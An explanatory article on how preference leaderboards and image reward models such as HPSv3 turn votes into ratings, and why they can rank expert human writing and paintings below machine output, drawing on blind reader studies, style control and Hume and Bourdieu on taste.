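# Preference Leaderboards That Rank Human Expert Work Below Machine Output

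## What a preference leaderboard measures

Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture. Polished AI-generated images score about 10 to 15, according to Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

A preference leaderboard ranks systems or works by how often, or how strongly, people or models prefer them. HPSv3 is one of many tools that turn these preferences into numbers. AI developers rely on such rankings for work that has no answer key, such as poems and posters, and they also train new models to score well. The rankings usually compare only machine output. When they include a painting, a scholarly review or a piece of code by a skilled person, that work sometimes ranks below quite ordinary machine output. To interpret such a result, readers need to know who did the judging, which works they judged, and how their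 choices became a number.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known leaderboard of this kind, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, chosen by the platform, side by side. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Other platforms have copied the format and are usually called "arenas" too. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask visitors to pick the better answer instead of giving marks out of ten because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scheme, which a choice between two answers doesn't require.

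Votes on their own are just a pile of wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts them into one number per competitor. Leaderboards usually show that number on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the formula is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Ri and Rj are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated side's chance to about 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to about 76%. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a ranking of things that AI models build, gives the same formula and notes that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

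Software calculates the ratings by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable under the formula. Suppose A beat B in 64 votes out of 100. The best fit puts A 100 points above B. If B beat C by the same margin, C lands 200 points below A, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no voter saw that pair. A leaderboard of a hundred models is feasible because voters don't have to compare every pair. The method also makes the strong assumption that a single number can represent each competitor across all voters and all prompts.

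Ratings also depend on how votes are counted. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by how rarely the platform shows that pair of models, so that popular match-ups do not dominate the fit. Arena at first used the classic Elo method, which adjusts both ratings after every game. *SciArena* (2025), which applies the arena format to questions about scientific literature, points out that these ratings depend on the order of the games. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but most language models in an arena stay fixed, so in December 2023 LMSYS switched to fitting all the votes at once.

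Only differences between ratings carry information. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the step that rescales Arena's numbers to the chess range "purely cosmetic", and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that one cannot simply subtract ratings from different arenas. A rating of 1,400 reflects how a competitor did against one set of rivals, as judged by one set of voters. Ranks can also mislead. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, observed that in early May only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth. By the formula above, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 57% of votes against the lower-rated one.

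Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. To check the quality of the votes, they had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles without knowing which model wrote which answer, and instructed them to look up the facts. The students agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of battles, and with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who missed factual errors.

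That is decent agreement, but visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B less often than the two students did, 81% of the time compared with 89% and 87%. Under the formula, those rates translate to a lead of about 250 points for the visitors and about 370 and 330 for the students. The more careful judges therefore put the same two models roughly 100 points further apart. The test also used chatbot answers, which a careful reader can check by looking things up, so it is weak evidence of how well a crowd would judge abstract painting.

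### Scores without voters

Collecting votes is slow, so developers train models to predict them. A reward model takes one output, say a picture together with the prompt that asked for it, and returns a single number r. Its training data are pairs in which a person has already picked a winner, and training pushes down this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

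The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the person chose the first. If the reward model scores the preferred picture 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the preferred picture 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and over about a million pairs, the scores come to reproduce the annotators' choices.

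This is Bradley–Terry again, with e in place of 10 and without the factor of 400. The big difference is that an arena rates only competitors that voters have judged, while a reward model can score any input, including kinds of work that none of its annotators ever saw.

HPSv3 follows this recipe but also estimates a spread around each score, so that doubtful labels do less damage. For its training data, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million comparisons among generated images and photographs. Most annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators went into training. A further batch came directly from the choices of Midjourney users. HPSv3 works well at the task it was trained for. On test pairs, it picks the picture that people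 preferred 76.9% of the time, and its ranking of image generators has a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

The two pictures in a training pair always answer the same prompt. Adding 3 points to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, because the 3 cancels in the subtraction. Training therefore constrains how pictures compare within a prompt, but how they compare across prompts depends on how the model generalises. The scores of 5.23 for *The Scream* and 12 for a generated landscape belong to different prompts, so the loss function doesn't guarantee that comparing them is informative, though it may well be.

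A cheaper method is to ask a general language model, with no preference training, which of two works is better. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents such model judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that are expensive to collect. In the Berkeley check, GPT-4 as judge agreed with the students on 76% to 81% of battles, about as often as the crowd did. A model judge's verdicts can go into a Bradley–Terry fit just as votes do, and the resulting table looks the same as one made from human votes.

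In practice, different kinds of score appear side by side. *Cosmos 3*, a 2026 report on a family of generative models, gives one image model's results on HPSv3 and on an aesthetic predictor, which rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. It also reports that the model ranked fourth overall in late May in a public vote run by the firm Artificial Analysis. All three results are treated as measures of what people like, but only the public vote involved people looking at the pictures being scored.

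### How human work gets a rank

Public arenas normally don't include human work. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, admit only models that the public can use, and only after at least 1,000 votes. The same mathematics can rank people, and the examples that come with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, rank basketball teams and Super Smash Bros. players. Human work gets a rank only if someone enters it, for example by adding human drafts to an arena as an anonymous competitor, running paintings through a reward model, or giving a model judge a pair of texts in which one is by a person. Expert human work entered to check the metric is a human anchor.

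A low rank is any case in which a metric places human expert work below machine output. A reversal is a low rank that contradicts qualified judges who compared the same works without knowing their source. Only a reversal is evidence that the metric disagrees with the experts. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documented a reversal in which researchers ranked human-written literature reviews first and a model judge ranked them near the bottom.

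So far, we know only that *The Scream* received a low rank. It would be a poor test case for a reversal because any qualified judge would recognise it, so the comparison could not be blind. Obscure work by good painters would be better. The result also depends heavily on which human work is included. Human work ranges from masterpieces to competent commissions to rushed drafts, and a metric that ranks a rushed draft below a good machine text is not obviously flawed.

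### Three explanations of a low rank

The score may correctly measure something other than the expert standard. The expert standard is the set of criteria that trained practitioners of a field apply, as shown by their blind judgements and their agreement with each other. Many leaderboards were never meant to measure it. Arena invites everyone to take part, explaining in its *FAQ* that good evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". If most visitors enjoy a tidy machine poem more than a difficult human one, a leaderboard with that aim should rank the machine poem higher. Guo and colleagues interpret HPSv3's low scores for art this way. They attribute the scores to what its makers aligned it to, not to a technical failure, and they object to that aim.

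Or the scorer may be wrong about work unlike its training data. Ma and colleagues' own tests show how large such errors can get. HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3, picked the preferred image 83.3% of the time on the older test set, which comes from the same collection as its training data. On the newer set, which has more recent generators and high-quality photographs, its accuracy was 65.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that drop must come from harder pairs, because HPSv3's accuracy also fell between the two sets, from 85.4% to 76.9%. The rest seems to come from images unlike HPSv2's training data. Errors of this kind are failures by the score's own standard, because people like those who supplied the training labels would disagree with the score.

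When a leaderboard ranks human expert work below machine output, the machine output is sometimes better by expert standards too. Anyone who assumes that the human expert must deserve to win will find fault with every metric that ranks the expert lower, including accurate ones.

More than one explanation can apply to the same scorer. It might predict popular taste well for generated images, where it was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, but poorly for oil paintings.

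### Telling the explanations apart

A blind comparison by experts is the most conclusive test. If people trained in the field compare the same works without knowing their source and also prefer the machine output, the low rank of the human work matches the expert standard and there is no reversal to explain. If they prefer the human work, the metric is either measuring something else or wrong. The comparison needs several experts per work, because how often they agree with each other limits how closely any score can be expected to match them. The two Berkeley students disagreed on 10% to 20% of battles, so it would be unremarkable for a metric to disagree with one of them that often. Where experts split evenly, there is no expert preference to compare the score against.

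When a score disagrees with experts, it may be measuring popular taste rather than expert judgment, or it may be wrong. To find out which, researchers can ask ordinary raters about the same works and keep their answers separate from the experts'. The score has captured popular taste if the ordinary raters agree with it, but has misjudged ordinary raters' preferences if they agree with the experts.

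Pooling the two groups' votes destroys this information, and no statistical refinement of the pooled rating can recover it. For example, 1,000 votes between a human story and a machine story might include 50 from professional editors, 80% of whom prefer the human story, and 950 from general readers, 35% of whom do. The human story would get 37% of the pooled votes, which puts it about 90 Elo points behind. The editors' votes alone would put it about 240 points ahead.

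Real votes do split this way, at least by language. Moondra and colleagues analyzed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages and found that the apparent noise in the global ranking came largely from groups of voters who agreed among themselves but disagreed with other groups. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of the 52 models overall but last among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Within the same error margin, five separate rankings could account for over 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking accounted for 21%. The data do not identify voters, so nobody can repeat this analysis by profession, the split that matters most for expert work.

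Failure to recognize what a painting shows is a poor explanation for its low preference score. As a control, Guo and colleagues ran about 10,000 paintings with machine-written captions through BLIP, a model that judges whether a text matches an image and has no training on preferences. The average score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 when the captions were shuffled among the paintings. Even a fairly small vision model can therefore recognize what the paintings show.

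Guo and colleagues go further and conclude that reward models understand the paintings and score them lower because they depart from mainstream taste. The control doesn't fully support this, because BLIP is a different model from HPSv3, and matching a picture to the words "a woman by a window" doesn't require understanding why the painter left her face unfinished. A scorer can recognise everything in a painting and still misjudge how much people would like it, so checking its score requires showing the painting to people.

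## How expert readers, general readers and public votes differ

The choice of voters can determine a ranking before any model is trained on it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of literary passages to trained writers and general readers, without saying which passage in each pair was machine-written. The trained writers mostly preferred the writing quality of the human passages, while the general readers leaned towards that of the machine passages.

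### Fifty authors to imitate

The 28 trained writers came from American creative-writing programmes, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop, that award the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they worked from 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what had to happen. They earned $75 per passage and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Three writers imitated each author, and Chakrabarty and colleagues paired each of the 150 human passages with a machine passage for the same author.

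The 28 writers then served as the expert judges, though never of their own work. For general readers, the researchers hired 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. On each pair, three experts and 19 general readers picked the better-written passage. The same number of each saw the author's original passage and picked the one closer to the author's style. Every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or let an AI write their reasons. This round and a later one on fine-tuned models produced 10,920 judgements in total.

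Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers pick the AI passage by the odds that they pick the human one. A ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI passage. On writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. On style, it was 0.16 among experts, while general readers had no significant preference (1.06).

These ratios look more dramatic than the votes behind them. If the AI passage wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the human passage's odds are (1 − p)/p. Dividing one by the other gives:

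odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

So the square root of the ratio gives the ordinary odds of an AI win. The paper's win probabilities for its fine-tuned models confirm this. A 58% win rate gives a ratio of 1.91, where the paper reports 1.87, and a 70% win rate gives 5.44, where it reports 5.42. The same conversion for the prompted models shows that experts chose the AI passage for quality about 26.5% of the time and general readers about 57.4% of the time. The figure for general readers falls within the 50% to 62% range that the paper reports across the three models.

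The table shows Chakrabarty and colleagues' results as win rates. It also gives Fleiss' kappa (κ), which measures agreement within a group. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees.

| Models and question | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Expert κ | General-reader κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
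| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

General readers barely agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.08, so one reader's choice hardly helps predict another's. But 19 readers on each of 150 pairs make 2,850 judgements, and a 57% preference for the AI passages over that many is very unlikely to be luck. With enough readers, even a weak preference can be measured precisely, and a leaderboard then shows it as a firm rank. Careless clicking wouldn't explain the preference either, because random choices pull the result towards 50%. If some readers weren't paying attention, the attentive ones must have chosen the AI passages more than 57% of the time.

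The expert judges were assessing work by their peers, and people who trained in similar workshops may share a taste that the human passages were likely to satisfy. The result may also be dated, because the models are from 2024 and newer ones may do better from a prompt alone.

### When the experts preferred the machine

For 30 of the 50 authors, all living, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the test was based on out of the training data. Training and running a model cost a median of $81 per author. Each model wrote one passage, which was compared with the three human passages for that author.

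The experts now chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. The human passages were by the same group of writers as before, so loyalty to peers alone is unlikely to explain the experts' earlier choices.

Part of the explanation seems to be that fine-tuning removed verbal tics from the machine prose. Pangram, a tool that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while general readers didn't penalise them. Clichés statistically accounted for 16.4% of that link among experts before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards, so experts must have objected mostly to something else in the prompted passages.

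A leaderboard built from the general readers' votes would rank the human writers below the machine in both rounds. This would reverse the experts' ranking only in the round with prompted models, where the experts, judging blind, preferred the human work. They preferred the machine's work when the models were fine-tuned.

It is less clear how far the fine-tuned result extends to literature at large. A 450-word passage tests sentences and voice but hardly tests plot. The human writers were also imitating another author, a task that suits a model trained on nearly everything that author published. And GPT-4o corrected grammar and small inconsistencies in the fine-tuned model's passages before anyone judged them.

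### How many experts it takes to change the order

The prompted passages show how much a pooled ranking depends on who turns up. Suppose an arena collected votes on their quality and 5% of its voters were experts. The AI's share of the vote would be:

0.05 × 26.5% + 0.95 × 57.4% = 55.9%

On the Elo scale, that puts the AI about 41 points ahead. If only experts voted, it would be about 177 points behind. Each additional percentage point of expert voters lowers the AI's share by about 0.3 percentage points, so the order flips when experts cast about 24% of the votes. Calculated from the ends of the paper's 95% confidence intervals for both groups, the threshold could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%.

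The study's own votes show the same effect. Experts were 3 of the 22 readers on each pair, or about 14%. Pooling all the quality votes on the prompted passages would put the AI about 22 points ahead. It would then be accurate to report that readers preferred the AI to trained writers, even though most of the experts did not.

Both experts and general readers preferred the passages from the fine-tuned AI, so no mix of the two groups would change the order. The AI would lead by about 54 points with experts alone and about 147 with general readers alone. The mix of voters therefore matters most where experts and general readers prefer different work. This also applies to the mix of people who label a reward model's data.

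The "Expert" in the name of Arena's "Expert" leaderboard refers to the prompts. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard uses the 5.5% of users' prompts that show the most depth and specificity. A March 2026 Arena help page instead describes the prompts as created by "expert contributors". Neither account mentions checking voters' training. The person who writes a prompt normally also votes on the answers, so hard questions about subjects like tax law probably bring in more knowledgeable voters. A detailed request for a short story is weaker evidence that the person who wrote it can judge short stories.

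### Popular taste in poems and pictures

General readers have also favored machine prose outside this experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

The gap was larger in a 2024 poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, even though the AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the data from 230 participants who rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. ChatGPT wrote the other five in the styles of five different poets. On a seven-point quality scale, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. Participants also thought a human had written 61% of the AI poems, but only 55% of the human ones.

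This is good evidence that people enjoyed those five AI poems more, but poor evidence about poetry in general. Most modern readers find Chaucer's English difficult, and the AI poems imitated other poets, so the two sets weren't directly comparable. No panel of poets or critics rated the same ten poems, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have reversed the ranking.

The public's preference for AI work was much weaker in pictures. In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers to guess which were made by humans. The human pictures were well-regarded works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustration. Alexander took the AI pictures from people who make AI art and left out any with obvious flaws, so they were better than typical generator output. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123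 people, most of whom also named a favourite. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged. On average, an AI picture was about 15% more likely than a human one to be somebody's favourite. The most popular picture, of a riverside café, was AI-generated.

The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI, so they don't represent the public. But their answers show that a voter's opinion of AI matters little when the source is hidden. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Of the people in the lowest-opinion group who picked an AI picture, 80% believed a person had made it.

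Authorship labels can change people's ratings considerably. In the poetry experiment, people who believed a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who believed an AI had. When judges know the source, their ratings reflect feelings about machines as well as taste, so the definition of a reversal requires blind judges.

### Long answers and bold type

The look of an answer also matters in chat arenas. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to train chat assistants and invited visitors to vote on the results. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Some of that must be because better assistants gave more information, but voters may also take length and tidy headings as signs of effort without reading closely.

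Arena tries to separate the two with a method it calls style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced in August of that year. It adds four measurements to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much the answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that difference. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide each difference by the total for both answers, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. They then rescale the differences so that the four weights are comparable.

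The software fits the strengths and the weights together. If longer answers win more often than the two models' identities would predict, the fit assigns that advantage to the length weight. The published rating is based on β alone and estimates how a model would do if its answers looked like its opponent's.

In the 2024 figures that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a difference of one standard deviation in length was worth about 43 Elo points (a weight of 0.249). Lists had the next largest effect, at about 5 points. These effects were large enough to change the leaderboard. When Li and colleagues controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. In *RSI Arena*, the top-rated assistant led the best agent-trained one by 21 points, but by only 1 point with style control.

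Style control has been the default view of Arena's text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena still adjusts the method by hand, according to its changelog. In August 2025 it turned style control off by default for answers that use web search, where style seemed to affect votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for two more biases in votes from a new type of battle, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

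Subtracting the effect of style is only right if style isn't part of quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and that their method can't separate the effects of length and quality on votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for signs that style control produces a better ranking. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, and controlled for vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length and formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Such small advantages add up across thousands of votes, and with all the adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

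The adjusted ranking didn't match independent measures of ability any better than the raw one. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after removing the effect of formatting and 0.64 after all the adjustments. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is within the margin of error. The benchmarks may miss things that style control does improve, but there is no evidence here that the controlled ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions, and say that settling the matter would take an experiment that varies an answer's presentation but not its content.

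Even perfect style control wouldn't replace expert voters, because it estimates what the same voters would choose if the answers looked alike and can't add a standard they don't apply. The literary passages were plain prose with the same word limit, so there would be little formatting or length to correct for. Adding a weight for clichés probably wouldn't help either, because the software estimates its weights from the votes, and general readers showed no sign of minding machine-like prose.

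### Whose judgement should count

David Hume gave the classic argument for trusting experts in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He accepted that beauty depends on how people respond, but argued that some people judge it better than others. Good judges, in his account, have sharp perception and good sense, have practised on many works and compared them, and have set their prejudices aside. Hume wrote that the "joint verdict" of such judges is the true standard of taste.

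Hume illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, someone finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom, which shows that the tasters had noticed something real that the others had missed.

The MFA readers sometimes independently identified the same specific flaw. In one passage, two of the three experts who judged the pair picked out an awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. Experts also agreed with each other far more than general readers did, as Hume would expect.

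In a good reply to Hume, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked in 2002 why ordinary people should care what ideal critics enjoy. A reader who prefers the machine's passage is not mistaken about their own pleasure. Levinson answered that critics who can appreciate works that have lasted for centuries are good guides to more rewarding experiences, so it is worth learning to see what they see. That is a reason to listen to experts, but it doesn't show that a reader who tries the experts' choice and still prefers the other passage is mistaken. The argument also relies on the test of time, and a passage written last year is too new for that test.

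The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a more suspicious account of taste in *Distinction* (1979), which used surveys from the 1960s to show that taste in France closely followed class and schooling. University teachers and artists were especially likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers favoured *The Blue Danube*. The more education people had, the more readily they rejected a sunset as a subject for a beautiful photograph and accepted something like cabbages. Bourdieu argued that people learn these preferences at home and at school, experience them as natural, and use them to distinguish themselves from those below. If so, what Hume called practice might mostly be the result of a privileged upbringing.

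One of Hume's own examples gives this some support. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan, a tinker's son, as the equal of the polished essayist Joseph Addison. Today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is a classic, and few people read Addison for pleasure.

Another possible explanation for the experts' agreement, following Bourdieu, is that people from selective writing programmes have had the same teachers and read the same books. Hiding the authors' names doesn't remove the influence of that training. The experts' switch to preferring the fine-tuned models doesn't refute Bourdieu either, because those models had learned to write like prize-winning authors, whom literary institutions teach students to admire.

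The social origin of a taste doesn't settle whether it reflects anything real. A wine taster may owe a fine palate to rich parents and still correctly taste the iron from a key in the cask. If experts say that a passage is full of stock phrases, anyone can count them. The more an expert verdict rests on features that outsiders can check, the less of it can be mere snobbery. Recruiting experts from different countries, traditions and social backgrounds would be a useful test. On Bourdieu's theory, their agreement should weaken as their schooling diverges, while Hume would expect much of it to survive. The 28 MFA readers were ethnically varied, but they all lived in the United States and came from similar programmes, so their judgments can't settle the question.

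Until someone runs that test, whose votes should count depends on what the ranking is for. A publisher who wants to know whether the public would like the prompted passages should use the 57% among general readers, even if critics disagree. A claim that a model writes as well as trained writers is about craft, so the 27% among experts is the better evidence, along with how much those experts agreed. The pooled 56% is of little use for either purpose.

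## Why image scorers rate paintings below generated pictures

When people compared pictures without knowing the source, they chose AI images only slightly more often than human ones. The gap is much larger in image scorers' ratings. Guo and colleagues used the scorer HPSv3 to rate about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a research collection that covers many styles and genres, and the paintings averaged 5.86. Pictures that Google's image generator Nano Banana made from ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the average painting scored about two standard deviations lower.

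Some paintings scored far lower. On a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a score of 1.73 for Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. Three of the LAPIS works on the poster scored below zero, the lowest a landscape at −4.28.

In August 2025 Ma and colleagues published average HPSv3 scores for 11 image generators. Kolors led with 10.55, and HunyuanDiT came ninth with 8.19. If added, the paintings would rank tenth of twelve, ahead of only Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (5.31) and the much older Stable Diffusion 2 (−0.24).

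### Comparing scores across prompts

The generators' average scores come from 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories such as food, animals and arts. The paintings were scored with their own machine-written captions instead. HPSv3's training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, so the paintings' place on the leaderboard is uncertain.

The leaderboard's averages by subject give some idea of how uncertain the paintings' rank is. Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 7.61 on science prompts and 10.16 on food, and Stable Diffusion 3 averages 4.09 on animals and 6.70 on characters. A change of subject can evidently move a generator's average by about 2.6 points, which is more than the gap between the paintings and HunyuanDiT. On arts prompts alone, Stable Diffusion 3 averages 5.98 and passes the paintings, which drop to eleventh. The paintings' distance from the leaders is harder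 to explain by subject, because Kolors averages 10.47 on arts prompts, 4.6 points above the paintings.

Even if the paintings and generated pictures were perfectly matched, the paintings' low rank would not show that the scorer reverses expert judgment, because no qualified judges compared the two sets blind. Agreement with popular taste would be easier to check. LAPIS records how much viewers liked its paintings, so researchers could test whether HPSv3 ranks those paintings in the same order as the viewers did.

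HPSv3 may be right that more people prefer the generated pictures but greatly overstate how many do. If the 4.6-point gap meant the same across prompts as within a single prompt, about 99% of people would prefer the generated picture. That would be surprising given Scott Alexander's blind test, in which AI pictures were only slightly ahead, though his test used different pictures.

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched prompts in a test with 2,928 deliberately unpolished photographs from AVA, a collection taken from an online photography competition. In each case, HPSv3 scored both the photograph and a clean generated image that ignored the requested style. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average. For photographs with analogue degradation, the look of damaged or ageing film, the gap was 13.2 points. A 5.90-point lead within one prompt corresponds to a predicted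 win rate of 99.7%, if one ignores the spread HPSv3 estimates around each score.

The photographers had entered an open competition and weren't necessarily experts, so this result is more about unusual style than expert work. But it shows that a human picture can match its prompt and still lose heavily to a picture that doesn't.

### Prompts that ask for something ugly

Guo and colleagues also tested whether scorers favour an unattractive picture when the prompt asks for one. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that raters of generated images usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten caption, and the scorers rated both against the rewritten caption. In one example, the rewritten caption asked for a noisy,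 badly lit image without background detail. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched this request 0.17 and the clean picture 11.56.

Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images, chose the picture that better fitted the prompt. Its choices agreed well with those of human raters (kappa 0.80). The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the picture Qwen3-VL chose. The last column gives each scorer's accuracy at predicting people's choices on HPSv3's own test set, as measured by Ma and colleagues.

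| Scorer | Built on | Correct on unconventional prompts | Correct on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no preference training | 97% | not tested |
| CLIP | no preference training | 91% | 49% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85% | 66% |
| HPS | CLIP | 84% | 64% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76% | 59% |
| MPS | CLIP | 71% | 64% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 57% | 65% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38% | 77% |

CLIP, like BLIP, measures how well a picture matches a text. The two groups tested slightly different versions of CLIP and HPSv2, so small differences between the columns mean little. But HPSv3, the scorer that best predicts people's choices, is also the worst at identifying the picture that fits an unconventional prompt, and it did worse than chance.

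BLIP's 97% slightly overstates its ability. The F1 scores that Guo and colleagues report, which combine two kinds of error, imply that the uglier picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have done nearly as well. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem, because a scorer that always made the same choice would get 0.5. On that measure, BLIP still reached 0.89, while HPSv3 reached only 0.39.

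The BLIP result works as a control because it shows that the prompts weren't too complicated for a fairly small model. ImageReward, which is BLIP further trained on human preferences, was right 76% of the time, while plain BLIP was right 97% of the time. The scorers built on CLIP also did worse than CLIP. In getting better at predicting preferences, these scorers seem to have become somewhat less sensitive to the prompt.

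This drawback varies a lot between scorers, though. PickScore and HPS did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a capable general model that matched Qwen3-VL's judgments 85% of the time, so preference training evidently doesn't have to produce a scorer like HPSv3.

The shuffled-caption test was a similar control for the paintings, and it showed that BLIP can match them with their descriptions. Neither control tests Qwen2-VL, the model HPSv3 was built from. The natural test would use the same prompts and paintings to compare Qwen2-VL before and after preference training.

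Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with emotions. They edited a face to show different emotions, and their poster lists HPSv3 scores of 14.60 for the happy version, 12.80 for the sad one, 11.40 for the angry one and 10.60 for the frightened one. They then asked for a negative emotion in the prompt and checked whether the matching face scored higher than the happy one. On HPSv3, it did so only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding rates were 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP, and 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward.

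It's debatable whether these count as mistakes. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to weigh fine detail, artistry and beauty and then choose the picture they preferred. Their instructions included the line "do not only consider the text and image correlation". An annotator following them might well choose a pleasant picture over a murky one that fitted the prompt better. HPSv3 would then predict the annotators' choices correctly but rank the wrong picture higher for a user who had asked for a murky one.

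### How HPSv3's makers chose the pictures

HPSv3's training images include few paintings. Of the roughly 1.09 million images in its dataset, 57,759, or about 5%, are high-quality images from the internet. Ma and colleagues drew these from a pool they describe as mostly photographs. They wanted real images as an upper limit of quality to compare generators against, and photographs served that purpose.

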